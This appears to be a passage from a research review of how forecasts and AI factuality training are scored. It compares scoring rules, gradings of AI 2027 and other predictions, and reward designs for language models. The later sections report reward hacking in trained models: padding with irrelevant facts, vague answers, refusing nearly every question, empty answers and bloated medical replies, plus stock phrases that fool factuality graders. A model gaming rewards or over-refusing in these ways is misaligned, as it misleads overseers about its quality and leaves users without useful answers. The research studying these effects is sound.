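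Averaging over all four outcomes takes dependence into account, unlike averaging the scores for A and B. In the recession example, the forecaster who knows the link expects a score of 0.156 and the one who assumes independence expects 0.168. Averaging over the four outcomes also penalizes incoherence, but only slightly. If a model's four probabilities add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/4 from each would improve its score by d²/16 whichever outcome occurs. For probabilities that add up to 120%, the improvement is 0.0025.

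The averaging doesn't remove the effect of bundling, because question sets with more pairs still tend to have lower scores. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models only on subquestions that all of them answered. In 11 of 16 such groups, they found a pair of weaker models that matched or beat the strongest.

They learned how much weight to give each model from half of the subquestions and tested those weights on the other half. They split the subquestions at random, so outcomes of the same pair could end up in different halves. These outcomes are not independent, since if "both happen" is true, the other three must be false. This probably made little difference because there were only two weights to learn. For their separate analyses of politics and finance, they kept all the subquestions of a question on the same side of the split.

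## How are numerical forecasts and written scenarios graded?

Many forecasts come without probabilities, such as a model's answer that a price will be 14 or a report's prediction that one company will overtake another. The Brier score and the log score can't grade these forecasts directly. The evaluator has to decide how close a forecast must be to count as correct, as with factual answers, and which parts of it to grade.

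### Scoring a model's single answer

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects new questions about the future every day. The system uses a Brier score to train models on yes-or-no questions, but models give plain answers on its daily test. The test has up to 50 questions of four types: yes-or-no, multiple choice with 3 or 4 options, multiple choice with 5 to 26 options, and numerical.

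The test grades choice questions by comparing the options the model selected with the correct ones:

score = 2 × correct options selected / (options selected + correct options)

For example, one question lists 22 terms and asks which ones Google will say on its next earnings call. If Google says 10 of them and the model selects 8, of which 6 are right, the model scores 12/18, or 0.67.

This is an F1 score, and like F1@K it can reward guessing. A football match has three possible results, and a model that selects all three scores 2/(3 + 1), or 0.5. Selecting one result scores higher on average only if that result is more than 50% likely. Selecting both options on a yes-or-no question scores 0, but the other choice questions have no such rule. A model that selected every option on the questions with 3 or 4 options would score at least 40% on average. The six leading agents that Han and colleagues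 tested scored between 37% and 47% on these questions.

For numbers, the score is

score = max(0, 1 − (error / (3 × standard deviation))²)

where the standard deviation measures how much the last eight values varied. An error of 3 earns 0.75 if the standard deviation is 2, and nothing if it is 1. The tolerance is therefore wide for a volatile price and narrow for a stable one, which a fixed 5% tolerance can't manage.

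The eight values include the outcome itself, so a surprising outcome widens the tolerance used to grade the forecast. If a price stays the same for seven days and then jumps, a model that predicted no change scores 0.11, however large the jump. Without the outcome, the standard deviation would be 0 and the model would score 0.

Scoring well under this rule is easy for anyone who knows the recent figures. For a series that fluctuates randomly around a fixed level, repeating the previous value would score about 0.8 on average. The six agents' average scores on numerical forecasts ranged from only 0.05 to 0.19, probably because they had more trouble finding the right figures than forecasting from them.

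*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. Agents had to predict a statistic on migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the true value was 4.48. One agent predicted about 27 because it was reading a different statistic. A version that kept notes on where to look predicted 5.24.

### Why the score ignores uncertainty

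Two models that both answer 12 get the same score, even if one puts nearly all its probability on 12 and the other spreads its probability from 6 to 18.

The score can reward an answer that the model believes is wrong. Suppose a model thinks a number will be either 10 or 14, with equal probability, and the standard deviation is 2. If it answers 10, it scores 1 if the number is 10 and 0.56 if it is 14, for an average of 0.78. If it answers 12, it scores 0.89 either way, so it does best by giving a number it is sure won't occur. That is harmless if everyone reads the answer as an average, but misleading if they read it as what the model expects to happen.

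To reward a model for stating its uncertainty, an evaluator has to ask for a range or a full set of probabilities. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates measures of error, which suit single numbers, from proper scoring rules, which suit probabilities.

### How question types affect the ranking

FutureWorld averages the scores within each question type, then gives the four types equal weight. A full day has 5 yes-or-no questions and 20 numerical ones, so each yes-or-no question counts four times as much as a numerical one.

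FutureX, a similar benchmark with weekly rounds, gives harder questions more weight. Wei and colleagues describe four levels, from single-choice questions with few options to open-ended questions about volatile quantities, which count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the score. FutureWorld's four types would have the same weights if every question on a full day counted equally. The last column below shows how equal counting would change the results of the top four agents, which Han and colleagues tested over four days.

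| Agent | Yes-or-no | 3–4 options | 5–26 options | Numbers | Equal weights | 10/20/30/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 81.3 | 47.4 | 15.7 | 11.7 | **39.0** | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3 | 42.8 | 8.0 | 18.8 | 37.7 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.8 | 47.1 | 20.3 | 16.8 | 37.0 | **28.6** |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 40.3 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 36.9 | 24.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 moves from third place to first. Under equal weights, it falls behind because of the yes-or-no questions, where it trails by 17.5 points. There were at most 20 of these questions over the four days, so the gap amounts to three or four questions.

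Wei and colleagues counted every FutureWorld question equally in their own test. Numerical forecasts made up 101 of the 216 questions, but weighting the four question types equally would not change the ranking of the 11 systems.

### Partial credit for written predictions

Long written predictions are harder to score. Xu and colleagues leave narrative commentary out of their survey unless it contains a scorable forecast. The most detailed public records come from people who grade human predictions, often their own.

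The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later as hits, partials or misses. A partial got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or who caused it. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

| Partials count as | Predictions from 2018–2024 | Predictions from 2025 | All 69 |
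|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 53% | 20% | 48% |
| Half a hit | 59% | 45% | 57% |
| Hits | 66% | 70% | 67% |

Half of the 2025 predictions were graded partially correct, so as a group they scored either much worse or slightly better than the earlier ones, depending on how much credit a partially correct prediction received.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives the reasons for each verdict, which show how much judgment goes into the grades. One prediction from 2019 was that Google would have a breakthrough in quantum computing, leading to at least five new start-ups in quantum machine learning. The breakthrough happened, but only about four start-ups appeared, so the prediction got a partial grade. It would be a miss under all-or-nothing grading but a hit with a 20% tolerance on the number of start-ups.

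The report was more lenient with a 2021 prediction that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image recognition test, with ten times fewer parameters. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53%, against a record of 90.88%, with about five times fewer parameters. The report graded the prediction a hit even though MaxViT met neither condition.

Similar reasons also led to different grades. The report predicted in 2023 that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse during the 2024 US election. The verdict was "Not yet, but there's still time", and the prediction was graded as partial. Another 2023 prediction was that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. The verdict was "Not quite yet", with a suggestion to allow another year, but this prediction was graded as a miss.

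Several predictions graded as partial combine an event that had happened with one that hadn't. For example, the 2025 report predicted that opposition to data centers would sweep the US and sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, but the report graded the prediction before the November elections, when the claim about swaying them couldn't yet be judged.

The report acknowledges that grading its own predictions involves judgment and advises readers to treat partial grades with suspicion. It also says it never edits the original wording. However, according to a note on its scorecard, the 2024 report broadened a prediction about a large AI company and an inference chip company to "acquires or builds", and that prediction counts as a hit.

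### Splitting a scenario into predictions

The State of AI Report at least publishes its predictions as a list. A scenario is a continuous story, so the grader also has to decide what the predictions are. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop until the end of 2027. Several people have graded its early parts:

| Grading | What it graded | Result |
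|---|---|---|
| *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) | Predictions for mid-2025 | Essentially all came true, about a month late |
| AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) | 15 numerical predictions, averaged by category | 58–66% of the predicted pace |
| The same | The same 15, averaged individually | Mean 75%, median 84% of the predicted pace |
| *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) | 53 predictions from the whole scenario | 51% confirmed, ahead or on track |

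These results are not directly comparable. A pace of 65% means that progress took longer than predicted, whereas 51% is a share of predictions.

The AI Futures Project's two results come from the same verdicts. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which has grown mostly on schedule, so they raise the average across individual predictions. The project prefers to average by category because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress. This weighting is reasonable, and it makes the project's own record look worse.

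The way of measuring a miss matters as well. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%. The actual score was 88% of the predicted one, but the increase was only 19% of the predicted increase. (By the end of the year the score was still only 81%, so "essentially all came true" was too generous, at least for this prediction.)

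The AI Futures Project's measure of pace gives credit for events that happen late. For example, OpenAI was predicted to reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 but reached it in October, which would count as a miss under a strict deadline.

For one prediction, the original claim is in dispute. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the project's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the project published, which contained an error. The baseline for another prediction changed after publication, when the project lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. This made the later level look further behind. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) wrote that the change arguably made the grading too harsh.

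The project graded the rest of the text passage by passage and found that most of it was on pace. Some predictions were easy, such as a description of how companies train models to follow written rules, which was already accurate when *AI 2027* came out. The text also contains clear errors. For example, it put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the project now estimates a lead of 0 to 2 months.

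The tracker's success rate depends heavily on how unsettled predictions are counted. Of its 53 predictions, 14 are confirmed, 3 are ahead, 10 are on track, 4 are behind, 13 are "emerging" and 9 can't be tested yet. If confirmed, ahead and on-track predictions all count as successes, the rate is 51% (27 of 53). Excluding the emerging and not-yet-testable predictions raises it to 87% (27 of 31), while counting only confirmed predictions as successes, out of all 53, lowers it to 26%.

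An average also hides differences between subjects. According to the tracker, predictions about security and other risks tend to be early, while most predictions about capabilities are late.

### When one prediction depends on another

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI able to do an AI researcher's work could arrive by 2027. He also expected the US government to take over the leading AI companies' work in 2027 or 2028.

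Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, groups the essay's predictions by subject. By May 2026, most of the predictions he examined about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. Most of the political ones had not come true, or the opposite had happened, though some deadlines are still ahead.

A simple count of successes would depend on how many technical predictions the grader lists. Aschenbrenner said that electricity would limit the growth of AI in the US and that companies would turn to natural gas. A grader could count these as two successes, or as one because both follow from the same shortage of power.

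Dubach also objects to averaging because a conclusion can depend on every claim behind it. The case for a government takeover needs rapid progress, a decisive military advantage and AI that people can control. He calls this a "series-circuit argument", because one failed part breaks the whole. If only two of the three conditions hold, per-claim grading gives 67%, even though the argument no longer supports its conclusion. All-or-nothing grading is a better fit for such an argument than averaging, which suits a list of separate predictions.

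Another grading of the essay, *How did Leo do* (2026), calls AI revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad, especially with months to go, and the post's author softened the wording. In another reader's scorecard, the clearest miss is instead the prediction that open-source models would fade.

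### Models as graders

Claude did most of the analysis for *How did Leo do*, using prompts and framing from the human author, and Gemini criticized the results in two rounds. *How did Leo do* added a section on competition between the US and China after a reader pointed out that this was central to the essay being graded. So a person still influenced which parts Claude graded and how harshly.

The *AI 2027 Tracker* uses AI agents to gather evidence and propose updates, and a human approves every status change. In a more casual exercise, *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt had AI assistants grade a set of predictions. One prediction was that keeping a character consistent across AI images would become "trivial". ChatGPT gave it 7 out of 10, on the grounds that "trivial" was still too strong, and Claude gave it 8.

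These examples show that models can produce plausible verdicts, but not that the verdicts are reliable. To test reliability, researchers could have several models and several people grade the same list of predictions separately, then measure how often they agree. They could also have each model split the text into predictions itself, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from splitting the text differently.

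### Fixing the rules in advance

Suppose an analyst predicts that by the end of next year the Oslo company will have 6,000 employees and will have overtaken its main rival. When that date arrives, the company has 5,800 employees, and it has more customers than its rival but less revenue.

| Headcount | Comparison with the rival | Per-claim score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | By revenue | 0 |
| Exact | By customers | 0.5 |
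| Within 5% | By revenue | 0.5 |
| Within 5% | By customers | 1 |

A grader who picks the rule now can defend any of these scores, and can easily choose the one that fits their opinion of the analyst. If the analyst had specified a 5% tolerance, a comparison by revenue, and weights of 1 for the headcount and 3 for the rival, every grader would have given a score of 0.25.

The rules also need to cover parts that remain unsettled. FutureWorld excludes questions whose outcomes it can't retrieve. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, this left only 28 of 50 questions. The exclusion is automatic, so nobody can use it to favor a particular model, but the remaining questions may differ from the excluded ones.

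Grading rules set in advance can't settle every dispute about wording. *AI 2027* predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. A footnote limited this prediction to behavior that users had not encouraged. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had written and partly on its own. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear how much this should count.

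Setting grading rules in advance also does not stop a forecaster from filling a list with safe predictions. The State of AI Report notes that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". A forecaster could address this by publishing a probability for each prediction, or by asking outsiders for theirs before the outcome is known. A correct prediction that others considered 10% likely would then earn more credit than one they considered 90% likely.

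## What do models learn when they are rewarded for true claims?

A forecaster can raise their score by filling a list with safe predictions. A language model can learn to do something similar, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward goes up but the quality it was meant to measure does not improve.

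Most of the experiments below compare several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This can happen with all-or-nothing grading, which gives 0 to a company profile with one error and to a profile with eight. Per-claim grading gives the two profiles different scores, but it also rewards any trick that raises the share of true claims by a percentage point or two.

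### All-or-nothing against per-claim rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison of the two rules in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real users' requests to chatbots. For their all-or-nothing reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against web passages and gives it 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. Their per-claim reward uses VeriScore to calculate the share of claims that the passages support.

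| Model and reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to general requests over a reference model's, adjusted for length. The VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards removed a similar number of false claims from the 8B model's answers, but VeriScore lowered its AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points and Binary RAR by less than one. The researchers found that the model trained with VeriScore had learned to add correct but irrelevant information and to replace details with general statements that are trivially true. VeriScore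 lowered the 4B model's score by only 3.3 points.

With Binary RAR, the 8B model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, and nearly all of the reduction was in false claims. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). About five false claims per biography remained, so the model would still rarely write a biography that is entirely correct.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain. In a quiz about people and things of varying fame, it declined to answer 55% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten anything.

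The reward alone doesn't explain this good balance. "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns 1, while an answer with probability p of being right earns p on average. A model that cared only about the reward would never answer. The other half of the training objective holds it back:

objective = average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how much that costs. With β at 0.001, the model did game the binary reward, by writing very short and uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 stopped this. (The failure probably concerns the 4B model, since the main 8B run used 0.001.)

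### Was it the aggregation rule?

Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute Binary RAR's success to judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit. But their two rewards differ in several other ways.

| | Binary RAR | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier judges | The whole answer at once | Each claim separately |
| Evidence | Eight longer passages per answer | Four shorter passages per claim |
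| A claim the evidence doesn't settle | Does no harm | Counts against the answer |
| Score | 1 or 0 | Share of claims supported |
| Training | 2,000 steps | 1,000 steps, stopped early to limit the loss of quality |

How a reward treats unsettled claims could matter a lot, because most of the unsupported claims in the original VeriScore study were inconclusive rather than contradicted. A reward that requires support therefore penalizes true but obscure details, and a model can avoid the penalty by sticking to generalities. That would produce the vague answers under any aggregation rule.

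Three further runs narrow this down:

- Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail still lowered answer quality. The pass mark was 50%, however, so an answer could pass with half its claims unsupported.
- Counting the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict also lowered quality, because the model wrote correct statements that were less relevant. Requiring support can't be the whole explanation, then. Under any share, an irrelevant true claim dilutes an error, and under all-or-nothing grading it can't.
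- Having the Binary RAR verifier give a rating from 0 to 10 led the model to adopt styles the verifier favored.

The last two results are evidence for a strict verdict. The missing run would keep VeriScore's own verdicts and give a reward of 1 only if every claim is supported. The two rewards would give full marks to the same answers and differ only in how they score the rest.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested something close to this. Their strictest reward is 1 if no sentence in the answer is unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise. They measured coverage against a list of points that a good answer to each question should include.

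| Model | Answers with every sentence supported | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| After training | 41% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 21% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| After training | 51% | 0.163 | 8.6 |

This all-or-nothing reward did make the models leave out what people had asked for. It also cut the Qwen model's win rate in creative writing from 21% to 11%. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Binary RAR's good result is therefore probably due in part to its tolerance of unsettled claims, along with the drift penalty.

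Wang and colleagues got a better balance when the all-or-nothing verdict made up only half of the reward, with coverage and relevance making up the rest. Coverage on the Qwen model rose to 0.499 and the creative writing win rate to 29%, but only 27% of answers had every sentence supported. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives a reward of 1 only if the reference material supports every claim, but it then subtracts penalties for formatting and information density.

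A rerun by another team found almost no difference between the two rewards. *Only Say What You Know* used both as baselines for its own training method and reports the F1 score from VeriScore, averaged over five test sets:

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
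| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

This score ignores relevance, so it could not have shown a loss of quality like the one on AlpacaEval, but it should have shown the improvement in biographies. With K = 20, going from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 would raise F1@K from about 0.35 to 0.51. In the rerun, the biography score of Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. Researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, so the rerun doesn't refute the original result, but it does suggest that the result depends on training details.

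Together, the experiments show that an all-or-nothing reward can remove false claims with little loss of quality, but not that it beats a per-claim reward when everything else is equal.

### Paying for detail and relevance

A per-claim reward can also keep answers useful if another part of it rewards usefulness. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) designed the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to discourage two shortcuts. A model can write less, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty, or it can change the subject. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

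Their reward for an answer with S supported claims out of T is

S / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + S) + μ × w

where w is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which by itself makes very short answers less attractive. The answer "The company is in Oslo" has a precision of 1 but scores only 1/2 on this term, while the profile with four correct claims out of five scores 4/6. The second term pays for detail and the third for relevance and general quality.

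They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and averaged the results over six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
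| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for precision and detail gave the worst answers, although it had the highest precision and would have looked best on claim counts alone. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with general facts that had little to do with the question. Rewarding precision and relevance, without detail, lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone, but raised the win rate above 50%. Their main model uses this reward.

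All the evidence comes from automatic grading, with no human checks of the answers. The training reward and the final test both use VeriScore, though they run it with different models.

### Five methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including the three-part reward above, which they call FactGRPO. FLAME and FactAlign, introduced earlier, also learn from scores for long answers. KnowRL and FAITH use rewards built for short questions. These are the results on 490 biographies:

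| Method | Claims | Precision | Precision counting only relevant claims as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method brought a substantial gain. Apart from FAITH's near-empty answers, the only significant improvement was in FactGRPO's F1@K for relevant claims, which was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's.

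Filler claims appeared in about two fifths of the long answers. The clearest examples in FactGRPO come from a first run whose reward had no relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. The full reward would hardly have discouraged it, because an on-topic biography with typical precision would score about 0.35, plus at most 0.1 for relevance.

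Discounting irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. These drops are upper limits, because the model that labeled claims as irrelevant was right about only 55% of them when both human annotators agreed.

Amatya and colleagues describe the filler as reward hacking, and FactGRPO's reward does rise with the number of filler claims. But the untrained model also wrote filler. On biographies, the relevance filter lowered the untrained model's score by 6.8 points and FactGRPO's by 4.1. On general questions, it lowered FactGRPO's score slightly more, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model. So the reward doesn't discourage filler, but these runs don't clearly show that training increased it.

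The reproduction also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME, which suggests that some methods had taught their models little. FactGRPO training ran for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Under the original setup, FactGRPO's biography precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% in the reproduction, compared with a rise from 25.9% to 47.1% in the original study. A single small run per method can't rule out gains from longer training.

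FAITH's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3. Most of its answers to general questions contained no claims, so its precision rises from 10.1% to 78.1% when the evaluator leaves out empty answers. If empty answers scored 1, as they would under a rule that penalizes only contradictions, precision would be about 97%. The shortening came mainly from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated short reference answers, rather than from the reward. Answers were already three words long after that stage.

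KnowRL shows how a reward can teach a model to refuse. Its correctness term gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining is better unless p is above two thirds. Four of the reproduction runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the time. A run with a suitable first stage and a lower learning rate kept refusals near 0.2%.

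KnowRL's released model scores 5.7% on SimpleQA, compared with 2.0% for the model it was trained from, but these scores exclude refusals. On 500 questions, refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### A fixed cost per claim

Extra true claims can't dilute a false one if the reward adds up points, as net scoring does. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use such a reward:

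(v₁ − 0.6) + (v₂ − 0.6) + … + (vₙ − 0.6)

where v is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a false one. A correct claim earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so a claim pays if it is more than 60% likely to be true. The Oslo profile earns 4 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.0, and would earn 1.6 without the wrong headcount. The single claim that the company is in Oslo earns only 0.4.

Without a deduction for each claim, any claim with some chance of being true would raise the model's expected reward. With a deduction of 1, a true claim would earn nothing, and silence would be safest. In Liu and Wang's tests, a deduction of 0.6 gave the best combinations of accuracy and recall, and 1.0 made the model too cautious.

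An irrelevant true claim still earns 0.4. To stop models from exploiting this, the whole answer gets −1 if a judge model rates it low on relevance, on whether its claims can be checked, or on whether it matches the answering model's reasoning.

The method, called CURE, has the model attach a confidence to each claim, and the final answer keeps only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8. The table shows the share of supported claims after each stage of training Llama 3.1 8B.

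| | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part reward, for comparison | 77.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| CURE after learning the format | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| After confidence training | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| After training with the cost per claim | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

CURE's final accuracy is well above that of the model trained with the three-part reward, but the per-claim penalty added only 0.4 to 1.9 points. Most of the gain came from confidence training, probably because better confidence scores helped the model choose which claims to drop. The comparison is slightly uneven because CURE lists its own claims for the grader, while an extractor lists the other model's claims.

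Liu and Wang first tried to train accuracy and confidence together by adding a Brier-score term, 1 − (v − p)², to the reward for each claim, where p is the stated confidence. About 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As training went on, most claims were true, so high confidence usually earned more reward. The rewards for different answers also varied mainly with which claims they contained, which obscured the signal about confidence.

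The combined formula also rewards the model for including claims it knows are false. If the model reports its true confidence p, a claim earns 0.4 + p² on average, which is positive even when p is 0, so the added term cancels the penalty for including such a claim.

CURE avoids this by training confidence separately, on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidence scores. The later reward for true claims then leaves the words about confidence unchanged. Rewarding true claims trains a model to be right but not to show how unsure it is, so truthfulness and honesty diverge in training as they do in evaluation.

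### Raising the score without training

Some automatic graders give credit for text that makes no factual claim. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested graders that score how well a summary matches its source. They built stock phrases, such as "the document discusses", from word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries.

Replacing a whole summary with a stock phrase raised four of the six graders' scores by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors. In one hand-picked example, the score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

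The effect was largest for small models built or adapted for this kind of checking. The phrases hardly affected the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to judge the summary directly. But it relied on its own knowledge. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it a source with false information, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

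They did not train a model on any of these scores. But the small checkers need little enough compute to serve as rewards, and a model trained on them could discover such phrases without anyone looking for them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies a related shortcut in models that answer from supplied documents. A sentence copied from the source always matches it, so a reward for supported statements favors copying, even though readers find copied answers less useful. The paper's method compares individual sentences and never rewards copied or empty ones.

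| Reward | Shortcut observed | Countermeasure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, fails on contradiction | Very short answers | Stronger penalty for drifting from the original model | Claims that the evidence doesn't settle go unpunished |
| All-or-nothing, every sentence needs support | Leaving out requested information | Separate credit for coverage | Fewer answers are fully supported |
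| Share of claims supported | Vague statements and irrelevant facts | Credit for beating a reference answer | A small credit can't outweigh a high score for off-topic facts |
| Share of claims plus credit for detail | More padding with general facts | Little or no weight on detail | Less detailed answers |
| Points for declining | Refusing almost every question | Better first stage and lower learning rate | Declining still pays below two-thirds confidence |
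| Fixed cost per claim plus a Brier term | High confidence in nearly everything | Separate training for confidence | Someone must choose the cost, and a judge model must spot irrelevant claims |
| Match with a source text | Copied sentences, and stock phrases even without training | No reward for copied or empty sentences, or a prompted language model as judge | The judge may trust its own knowledge over the source |

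## What do models learn when they are rewarded by a weighted checklist?

Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward differed in more than their aggregation rule. Training on rubrics, the weighted checklists that benchmarks such as HealthBench use, allows a cleaner comparison. In one experiment, researchers kept the wording of every criterion but changed how the reward combined them. This experiment and the related ones below measure answer quality, mostly on medical questions, rather than honesty.

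### The same criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a small model, Qwen3-4B, changed when researchers trained it on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. A judge model marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts.

The researchers tested the model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Rubric coverage uses criteria written for each conversation, much like the training checklists. Appropriateness uses separate physician criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. These cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

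Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Published work usually reports only coverage, and by that measure the training would have looked like a success. The average answer grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. One criterion was to avoid a wordy referral that could distract the user from seeking care.

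The researchers then sorted each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A response earns a group's combined points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In one case, a patient had neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The 32 criteria formed four groups: recognizing an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). If points were added criterion by criterion, a response that left out the urgent warning signs would lose 10 of the 233 points. If that criterion belonged to the emergency group, the response would lose all 59 of the group's points.

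The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names a mistake that voids the group. Because ProRubric changes the wording, the variants that keep the original criteria are better evidence about aggregation. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
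| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
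| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

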